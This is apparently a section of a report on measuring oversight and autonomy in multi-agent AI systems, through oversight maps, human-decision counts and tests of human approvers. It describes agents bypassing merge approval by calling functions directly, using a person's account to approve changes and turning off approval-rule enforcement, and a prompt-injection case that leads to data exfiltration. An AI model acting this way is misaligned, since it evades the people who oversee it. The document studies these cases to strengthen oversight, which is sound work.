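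The two arrangements have the following arrows. The engineer is the only human, so the human arrows are those that start from the engineer.

| Power | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Engineer → planner; planner → coders | Same as A |
| Approve merges | Engineer → coders | Reviewer → coders |
| Approve releases | Engineer → planner | Same as A |
| Block | Reviewer → coders, by sending a change back | No arrow besides the power to refuse approval |
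| Correct | Reviewer → coders; engineer → coders | Same as A |
| Stop | Engineer → all five agents | Same as A |
| Answer escalations | None | Engineer → the agent that asked |

The arrow for escalations should look different from the others, perhaps dashed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* distinguishes a checkpoint, where the work always pauses for a person, from an escalation, where the agent decides whether to pause. The engineer's approval of releases is a checkpoint, so it doesn't depend on the agents' judgment. An escalation reaches the engineer only if an agent recognizes that it needs help.

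In arrangement A, the chain of oversight for a merge leads directly to the engineer. In arrangement B, it leads to the reviewer, whose approvals nobody else has to approve. Unless an agent escalates the case, the engineer could prevent the merge only by watching the agents at the right moment and switching them off in time. The engineer can still undo the merge later or refuse the release that would carry it to customers, but a release contains 40 merges on average, and the engineer would have to notice the bad one. The chain for releases leads to the engineer in both arrangements. For most other actions, such as reading files and running tests, it leads only to the off switch.

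*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar trace. It extracts a graph of the possible steps from systems built with any of four common agent frameworks, and it has two checks for human involvement. The simpler check looks for a human step anywhere in the graph. The stricter one removes all human steps and looks for a remaining path from the start to a sensitive tool. If there is one, the system can use that tool without human involvement. Arrangement B would pass the simpler check because the engineer approves releases. It would fail the stricter check if merging counted as sensitive, because a coder's change can go through the reviewer into the shared code without the engineer.

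Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows, ten of which had no human step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the result isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The tool's graph also differs from an oversight map because it shows the steps of the work and their possible order. A person who takes no part in the work but holds an off switch would presumably be missing.

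A rater has to trace every route to an action, including unofficial ones. *Guarded Commits* (2026) discusses a case much like arrangement A, in which a person examines a coding agent's changes before a merge. If the agent can use the merge credential, it can bypass approval by calling the merge function directly. The approval arrow represents actual oversight only if the credential works solely through a component that checks for approval.

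Most agent projects seem to have overlapping routes to similar powers. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agent projects and found such routes in 152. Of those 152, 142 had some kind of approval or authorization control, so a control that doesn't cover every route is a more common worry than having no control. In 123 of the projects, an action might escape a check if the agent reached it through a different mode, such as an automatic one. Dai and colleagues looked for visible controls in the projects' files but didn't test them, and they present these cases as situations to review, not as confirmed flaws.

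To find approval loops, the rater follows only the approval arrows between AIs and checks whether they return to their starting point. Neither arrangement has such a loop. One would appear in arrangement B if the company let the reviewer write its own fixes and had a coder approve them. The coder and the reviewer could then approve each other's changes indefinitely, and both would look supervised. The engineer's approval of releases wouldn't break this loop, because the changes would already be in the shared code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) covers a different problem, in which agents keep repeating costly actions because nothing limits the repetition. A coder and a reviewer that keep sending the same change back and forth have that problem even if only the reviewer can approve anything.

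### Finding the arrows in a real system

In a real system, much of the evidence for the arrows is in the code that connects the agents. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could grade autonomy from this code without running the agents. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, measure the system's possible impact, and the other three measure oversight. The table gives the researchers' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

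| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed way | No limit on their interaction | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
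| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Overall agreement between raters was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial. It was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's settings. It was highest for orchestration and human involvement, which matter most for an oversight map. This is encouraging, though ten applications is a small sample and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

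The main evidence about human involvement was each AutoGen agent's "human_input_mode" setting. An agent set to "always" asks a person for input after every step, although it may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent set to "terminate" asks the user only about ending the work, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for human input.

The setting applies to individual agents, so it can give a false impression of the whole system. Cihon and colleagues warn that one agent may talk to a person while running many others that get no direct human input. They found this pattern in Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data. In each application, one agent required a human, while the agents that did the work ran without one. Arrangement B is similar, because someone looking for human involvement would find that the engineer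 approves releases, even though the reviewer alone decides most merges.

The scoring of this pattern is inconsistent. Under the study's guide, an application with mixed settings belongs in the middle level for human involvement, but the published scores put Dream Team in the higher level and GraphRAG in the lower one. The two may differ in ways the paper doesn't describe, but a single score evidently hides too much here. An oversight map avoids the problem by showing separately which agents answer to a person.

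Cihon and colleagues hoped to use AI graders to extend the method to all open-source AutoGen applications. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an extension or repeated the original study, but researchers have scaled up parts of the idea. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) automatically classified 177,436 agent tools and found that tools for taking action grew from 27% to 65% of usage in 16 months, which concerns impact rather than oversight. Xavier and colleagues' tool is closer to what a rater needs, but it has trouble recognizing human steps. In one of the four frameworks, it identifies them by looking for "human" in their names, so it would miss an approval step called "manager_signoff".

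Code inspection can also miss oversight that exists only in written instructions. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million skills, reusable files of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. They estimate that about one in 17 contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking. Of the loosening instructions they labeled by hand, 70.1% applied unconditionally. Instructions that tightened oversight were more common, but they are also only text, so another file can contradict them, for example by telling an agent to publish a release without asking.

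The rater should therefore mark whether software enforces each arrow or an instruction merely requests it. A limit built into a tool blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent attempts. Automated searches can help find the relevant instructions but aren't reliable enough to replace reading them. The best general-purpose model that Sanko and Tian tested caught 61% of the loosening instructions, and about 30% of its detections were false alarms. If an arrow is still in doubt, the rater can try the action in a test copy of the system. In arrangement A, the rater could tell a coder to merge a harmless change without the engineer's approval and see whether the merge goes through.

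## Counting the decisions that humans still make

The oversight map shows what people can do, but not how often they do it. In arrangement B, the engineer can stop every agent but makes only a few decisions a week, while the agents take 20,000 actions. A rater can measure this by counting human decisions over a fixed period and comparing them with the agents' actions.

### Four measures

For a period of length T, let N be the total number of actions the AI members take and H the number of decisions humans make. Let A(AI) and A(human) be the numbers of approvals that AIs and humans give. Let R be the number of requests that an AI reviewer has the power to settle, and E the number of those requests that the reviewer or the requesting agent passes to a human.

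The table shows the measures for a week at the software company, assuming that the agents run day and night, that every merge and release eventually goes ahead, and that all six escalations in arrangement B are merge requests that the reviewer passes to the engineer.

| Measure | Formula | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions per 1,000 actions | 1,000 × H / N | 20.5 | 0.8 |
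| Share of approvals given by AI | A(AI) / (A(AI) + A(human)) | 0% | 96% |
| Escalation rate | E / R | Not applicable | 1.5% |
| Actions between human decisions | N / H | 49 | 1,250 |
| Time between human decisions | T / H | 25 minutes | 10.5 hours |

The engineer makes 410 decisions in arrangement A and 16 in arrangement B. The last two rows are versions of one measure. The version in actions is the inverse of the first row, but it is often easier to picture.

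The share of approvals given by AI doesn't measure how much needs approval. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team whose coding agents revise their work until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may review the changes but don't have to, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing, so the AI share must be close to 100%. If a collective requires no approvals, the share is undefined, although people there may make even fewer decisions than on OpenAI's team.

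A low escalation rate can mean that the agents rarely need help, that they fail to notice when they need it, or that there is nobody to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of the last case. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it shuts itself down instead.

The count also depends on what the rater treats as one decision. An approval, a refusal, an answer to an escalation and an interruption should each count once. So should a choice that covers many items, such as approving a release that contains 40 merges. Clicking "don't ask again" also counts once because it creates a rule. The engineer's weekly goal doesn't count because every collective needs a goal from somewhere.

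Raters should count corrections made during set-up separately. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a research agent for materials science, divides human interventions into one-time capability building and oversight of each run. For example, when the agent needed a safeguard against killing other people's processes on shared machines, someone wrote it into the agent's reusable instructions and didn't have to repeat the correction. The paper treats only the oversight of each run as the true measure of continuing autonomy. This is reasonable for a stable system, but a developer could label every awkward intervention as set-up. Raters should therefore report both numbers and check whether the set-up corrections stop.

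### Codex before and after the reviewer swap

Trębacz and colleagues published enough figures to calculate these measures for Codex, which needs approval only for actions that reach outside its sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, the agent that replaces the user as approver. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

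| | User approves | Auto-review approves |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 720 | 3 |
| Human decisions per 1,000 actions | 72 | 0.3 |
| Share of approvals given by AI | 0% | At least 99.6% |
| Escalation rate | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Actions between human decisions | 14 | 3,333 |

Human decisions fall by a factor of 240. OpenAI itself reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. It calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox setup, so neither number can be assumed to hold at another company.

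The 720 decisions in the first column are hypothetical. They are the requests a user would have answered if they had approved everything by hand, which many users don't do. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox, and that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. The real fall in human decisions may therefore be smaller than in the snapshot, so a rater should count decisions from a company's logs instead of inferring them from a product's settings.

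The three decisions in the second column may be too few, because they don't include the times a user interrupted Codex unprompted. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, requests to operate other apps on the computer also still go directly to the user. The documentation describes one case that is hard to classify, in which a user approves an action that Auto-review has denied. The approval permits only one retry, which Auto-review examines and can deny again. It seems best to count the approval as a human decision only if the action then runs, because otherwise it had no effect.

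Both modes fit level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only removes obstacles and approves consequential actions. The user who approves by hand does so 720 times, and the user of Auto-review removes an obstacle three times. Neither user helps plan the work, which a user would do at level 3, and both can do more than read logs and press an off switch, which is all a user can do at level 5.

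Many of the 720 requests may not be consequential, since Trębacz and colleagues describe them as often being mundane network calls or simple scripts. That doesn't make the manual mode level 3, because approving trivial actions as well as important ones gives the user no part in the planning. The level is the same before and after the swap, so readers can see the change only if the count appears beside the level.

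*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, recommends a similar supplement because systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much they depend on people. Its rate is the number of mandatory human checkpoints divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. If every request to leave the sandbox counts as consequential, Codex's rate falls from 1 to 0, because the three remaining stops are escalations rather than mandatory checkpoints. The rate is therefore a good measure of human control that doesn't depend on the agents' judgment, but it misses decisions that reach people in other ways.

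### Choosing what to count against

The amount of work in one "action" varies between agents. One agent may open ten files with ten commands, while another uses a single command. A developer could therefore halve the number of human decisions per 1,000 actions by making the agents work in smaller steps, without people making any fewer decisions. The rate is most useful for comparing two versions of one system that log actions in the same way, as in the Codex snapshot.

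Companies also publish their figures in different units. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent in the code editor Cursor that has the same name as OpenAI's. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Comparing this with Codex's 0.3 decisions per 1,000 actions would require knowing how many actions a chat contains. If each interrupted chat had one interruption and chats averaged 200 actions, the rate would be 0.35 per 1,000 actions, close to Codex's. If chats averaged 20 actions, it would be 3.5.

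Even within one company, the unit can change how large a difference looks. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of Zafin's agent system for software development, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of two. The average was 3 for one body of code and 2.6 for another, which is 13% lower. But the second needed more cycles of work per request, 9.4 on average compared with 6.7. Dividing the averages gives about 0.45 interventions per cycle for the first and 0.28 for the second, which is 38% lower. The figure per request is more useful for planning staff time, but the figure per cycle seems better for rating autonomy because it shows how much the system does between interventions.

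Averages can also hide a few cases that need a great deal of help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore measures the proportion of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions. At k = 0, this is the proportion it completes alone. The paper also counts the total interventions on completed tasks only, so that failed attempts don't distort the total. In some of those attempts, the agent kept repeating a forbidden action, and a person watching would soon have noticed that it was making no progress. The paper tests agents on benchmarks and assumes that a person would approve every request, so the measures would need adapting for a working collective, where people sometimes refuse.

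### Time, interruptions and human involvement in Claude Code

The largest public dataset on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work had nearly doubled in length. The median stretch stayed near 45 seconds over several months, so the growth came from a very small share of the work.

Experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Human control doesn't always fall as much as approvals do, so the count should include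 interruptions.

The extra interruptions probably don't replace all the lost approvals, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user prompt led to about ten actions on average. At that rate, a rise from 5% to 9% of turns adds about four interruptions per 1,000 actions, while the Codex snapshot had 72 approvals per 1,000 actions that could be lost. The comparison is rough because the two products may ask for approval at different rates.

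Turn duration is misleading when several agents work at once. Suppose a coding agent splits a job among eight subagents, which work in parallel for ten minutes without consulting a person. The turn lasts ten minutes, but it would last 80 if one agent did the same work in sequence. The system would then look eight times as autonomous, although people decided nothing in either case. Anthropic recognizes that subagents shorten turns. Raters can avoid this problem by adding up all the agents' working time or counting their actions.

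Parallel work also makes the time between human decisions ambiguous. If each of five agents asks the engineer one question an hour, the engineer gets a question every 12 minutes on average, but each agent works for an hour between answers. The 12-minute figure describes the engineer's workload, while the one-hour figure describes the agents' independence. The rater should say which of these a reported time describes.

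Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single uses of a tool by an agent, from the wider range of products that other companies build on its models. It had Claude judge the context of each call. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

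The 73% is the share of tool calls counted as having a human involved, not the share of decisions that humans made. If a person makes one request and an agent then makes 50 tool calls, all 50 might count. Claude also sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for instance when a person's message was only text that an agent was analyzing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

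But looking at single calls can also miss human review that happens later. In arrangement A, no person is involved when a coder calls a tool to edit a file, and only 410 of the week's 20,000 actions, or about 2%, need the engineer's approval. Someone who saw the calls one at a time would conclude that the coders worked almost unsupervised. Yet no edit can enter the shared code until the engineer approves the merge. Anthropic warns that its customers may have such later reviews where it can't observe them. A rater with access to the whole system can follow each change to the merge and record the engineer's decision there.

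In Anthropic's later study, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This measure suits an autonomy rating better than a count of prompts or calls, because it ignores the many actions that involve no real choice. However, the classifier's list includes choices that the user made in the original request, whereas the count of human decisions leaves them out. The study also excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which presumably have the fewest human decisions.

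### Weighting decisions by consequence

All these counts give the same weight to an approval to fix a typo as to an approval to delete a customer's records. A weighted count gives more weight to actions that could do more harm or are harder to undo. If w is the weight of an action, and h is 1 when a person decided it and 0 otherwise, the weighted human share is the sum of w × h over all actions, divided by the sum of w.

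Suppose two collectives each take 1,000 actions. In each, 990 are edits to drafts, which anyone can undo, and 10 are permanent deletions of customer records. In collective X, people decide on 50 of the edits and none of the deletions. In collective Y, they decide on all 10 deletions and none of the edits. An edit has a weight of 1 and a deletion a weight of 100.

| | Collective X | Collective Y |
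|---|---|---|
| Human decisions per 1,000 actions | 50 | 10 |
| Weighted human share | 2.5% | 50.3% |

People have five times as much say in X as in Y if every action counts equally, but 20 times as much say in Y as in X if the actions are weighted. The exact weight of a deletion isn't critical, because people have more say in Y whenever a deletion weighs more than five times as much as an edit, and it would be hard to argue for a lower weight.

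Anthropic's February study illustrates why the distribution of human decisions matters. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in the study appeared irreversible, and about 27% had no sign of human involvement. These figures don't show how many of the irreversible calls were among that 27%, which could be all of them or none.

The choice of weights is harder in less extreme cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) names five properties that should limit how far a company automates an action:

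- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
- whether something independent of the acting model can check the result
- whether an attacker could influence the action.

The paper ranks reversibility as the most important of the five factors because it makes the loss from an error recoverable. Severity and reversibility seem the most suitable for weighting human decisions, since the other three factors mainly concern whether review is possible or needed.

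Anthropic compared harmful actions in Claude Code sessions on a scale that combines severity and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a working database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A scale like this ranks actions, but it doesn't show how many database deletions are as bad as one leak. If a rater used the scores as weights, a leak would count for less than one and a half deletions, which is surely too little.

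*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems that avoids such arithmetic. It directs effort according to consequence and not frequency alone, but it never combines severity rankings into a single score. It classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible, and a safeguard doesn't lower the class. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions, but its rule about safeguards is important for rating collectives. If having an AI reviewer cut the weight of a deletion from 100 to 10, collective X's weighted human share would rise from 2.5% to 4.6%, even though people made no more of the decisions.

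Companies with enough records can base the weights on what has gone wrong before. At Meta, an agent called RACER writes routine code changes, and a system called RADAR decides which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. RADAR applies fixed checks, a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer that reads the code. It sends a change to a person if any of these finds a problem (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). In one example from the paper, the prediction model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If people reviewed only the flagged changes, they would review 10% of changes when all changes count equally, but 60% when only those that cause incidents count.

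RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them, or 62%, to Meta's code. Most of the rest presumably went to human reviewers. These figures don't give an exact count of human decisions, because people wrote some of the changes and reviewed some only after they were added. The changes that RADAR handled caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. This is weak evidence for the quality of AI review, since RADAR selects the changes that are least likely to cause trouble. A prediction model trained on past incidents may also give too little weight to kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

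For most collectives, the best solution is to report the counts for each class of action separately. This keeps the information that weighting is meant to supply and lets readers apply their own weights. The software company's table would look like this.

| Class of action | Decided by the engineer in A | Decided by the engineer in B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Merges | 400 of 400 | 6 of 400 |
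| All other actions | 0 of 19,590 | 0 of 19,590 |

The overall rate of human decisions falls from 20.5 to 0.8 per 1,000 actions, but the table shows that the entire drop is in merges, which the engineer can undo. A buyer who cares mainly about what reaches customers might therefore accept arrangement B, provided the engineer examines each release before approving it.

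## Checking that a recorded human approval was a human decision

For arrangements A and B, the rater counts each human approval in the company's logs as a human decision, so 400 merges logged as approved by the engineer count as 400 human decisions. But an agent may have given some of those approvals through the engineer's account, or the engineer may have given them without judging the changes. To detect the first problem, a rater has to find out who can use the account. The second is harder to detect because it depends on how carefully the engineer considered the changes.

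### Approvals through a person's account

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the first problem. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a startup that makes credit-analysis software, and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted its records to show who had approved each change to its product. No change could enter the main code until it had passed automated tests and an account other than its author's had approved it. Manji and both engineers used Claude Code, and Manji ran many sessions in parallel. The agents had no accounts of their own on GitHub, which hosts the code, so Manji's sessions used Manji's account.

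Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of those sessions. Between 28 September and 16 October 2026, the records contain 360 approvals from accounts other than the author's, 259 from the engineers' accounts and 101 from Manji's. An agent submitted all 88 of the approvals from Manji's account that were for the engineers' changes. From 3 October, 263 changes entered the main code, not counting a bot's routine updates. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as an ordinary approval by the technical lead.

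Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which. A rater should therefore list such approvals as undetermined rather than as human or AI decisions.

The engineers' 259 approvals are better evidence of human decisions, but Manji had no transcripts from their computers to check who submitted them, so he asked the engineers how they worked. One said that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings, reads the draft and decides whether to post it, usually after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is a display of what has changed). The other reported reading more of the code and checking the tests that the agent wrote. These are only two people, and they were answering their manager, but by their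 account a person did make the decision, often relying on an agent's reading.

The record can also leave out part of a real human decision. One of the engineers approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes went into the code without the fix.

Larger studies have the same difficulty. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests (proposals to merge a change) made with five AI coding tools, mostly in mid-2025. An automated account merged only 54 of them. In 33 of those cases, a person had already completed a review, so the software may only have been carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person might have told GitHub to merge the change once the tests passed, or an agent might have decided by itself. The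 logs don't show which, because they record who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper bound on the merges that agents decided, but Manji's study suggests that the true number could be higher. Chung and Hassan identified automated accounts by their type and name, so they would have counted an agent working through an account like Manji's as a person.

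Counting reviews doesn't help much in establishing that a human made the decision. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often steering an agent rather than evaluating the change themselves.

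A rater should first check whether any agent can use an approver's login. If so, the rater can match the approvals to commands in the agents' transcripts, as Manji did, and ask the approver about a sample. A match shows who submitted an approval, but only the approver can say who decided, and they may not remember. Preventing the problem is easier, and Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and recording decisions through a channel that agents can't use. Agents should also be unable to change the approval rule. Before the team at Bashi AI tightened its practice, agents using Manji's account had repeatedly turned off the rule's enforcement so they could merge changes.

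### Approvals without judgment

A person who clicks "approve" may not have considered the action. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automatic check used in Claude Code's auto mode.

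The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six. This means that both blocked 137 commands, and about 110 were blocked by neither.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
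| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers did worse on the commands that the check missed, stopping six of them (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six commands are too few to say much about why, but there is no sign here that people make up for the check's weaknesses.

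The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when nothing has warned them to expect one, but not how often developers do so on their own projects. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A rater would need to know how many harmless commands a check blocks as well.

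Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users mostly chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They had good reason to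 stay alert, because supervising was their only task, the prompts used plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The two experiments suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on the setting, and that a rater can't assume either figure applies elsewhere.

Yan also tested a form of escalation with another group. A model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to each participant. These participants answered fewer prompts but still approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. So even when an agent escalates every excessive action, people may still approve many of them.

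### Fatigue and missing information

People approve things they shouldn't for at least two reasons. The first is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop considering them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same.

The second is that the prompt may leave out what a person would need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient. Nothing in the request looks wrong, so even an attentive person would probably approve it.

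Both problems appear in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

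Studies suggest that few developers pay close attention to every request. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

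A rater who sees an engineer review an agent's code carefully can't assume that the engineer also examines the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than among the others. Approval without close review was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, so training people about the risks may not be enough.

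Watching the agents work might make up for hasty approvals. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. The developers put more effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Most of them worked at one large company and gave agents small tasks, which may explain some of the difference from the survey. A rater should find out how the people overseeing a particular collective check its work.

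### Where people should decide

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, and most commands are probably harmless, so these figures don't measure how carefully people review each kind of request or how often they would catch something dangerous. But the high rejection rate for plans shows that users are making choices, which is what an autonomy rating is meant to measure.

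A user can also usually tell whether a plan matches what they want, but may not know what a long command does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% mentioned stopping a risky or destructive command.

This suggests that a boundary human (a person outside the collective who sets its goals, receives its output or answers its requests) should decide on plans instead of individual steps. But a plan doesn't guarantee what the agents will do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who treated the plan as an accurate account of the work and checked it instead of the code. In the invoice example, the user would have been right to approve a plan to send summary totals, because the agent departed from it only later. So people also need to decide on the few actions with serious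 consequences, with enough information to see what led to them.

At the software company, the engineer could approve the planner's division of tasks at the start of each week and then each release, but not each merge. That would be about 11 decisions a week, few enough to consider properly. The AI reviewer could provide internal oversight by comparing each merge with the approved plan.

### Tests of human approvers

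The most direct test is to plant errors among the real requests and count how many the approver stops. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is a useful model. They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
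| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Refusals of good requests matter because someone could score perfectly on bad requests by refusing every request.

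Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, but bad requests are rare in real work, so people may stop looking for them. The rater should therefore plant errors sparingly during ordinary work. In arrangement A, the rater might plant five faulty changes a week among the 400 merges, for four weeks. The AI reviewer would probably send some of them back, so the rater has to insert them after its review to test the engineer separately. Software must also keep them out of the shared code if the engineer approves them.

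Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a fairly attentive approver from an inattentive one, but too few to measure the catch rate precisely. An engineer who catches 60% of errors, about the rate in Yan's experiment, would stop 12 of the 20 on average. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would stop two or three on average and would miss all 20 about 5% of the time.

The time spent on each approval is easier to collect, since most systems log it. An approval that comes two seconds after a 500-line change appears can't have involved reading the change. A long delay is weak evidence that the approver read it, because they may have been away. More time also doesn't always mean better judgment. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the linked evidence decided faster than people who had the full log, and they didn't approve more bad requests.

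A written review isn't proof of attention either. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes, each with a review of at least 459 characters. The engineer who described using review agents said the agents draft such reviews, so a review's length is weak evidence of how closely a person looked.

The override rate is the share of requests that the approver refuses or changes. A very low rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the approver is inattentive. For example, OpenAI's Auto-review is software that doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it gets from Codex. An approver who refuses 3% of requests at random also has the same override rate as one who refuses exactly the 3% that are dangerous. The rater can tell these two approvers apart by planting errors, and should use the override rate mainly to choose where to plant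 them.

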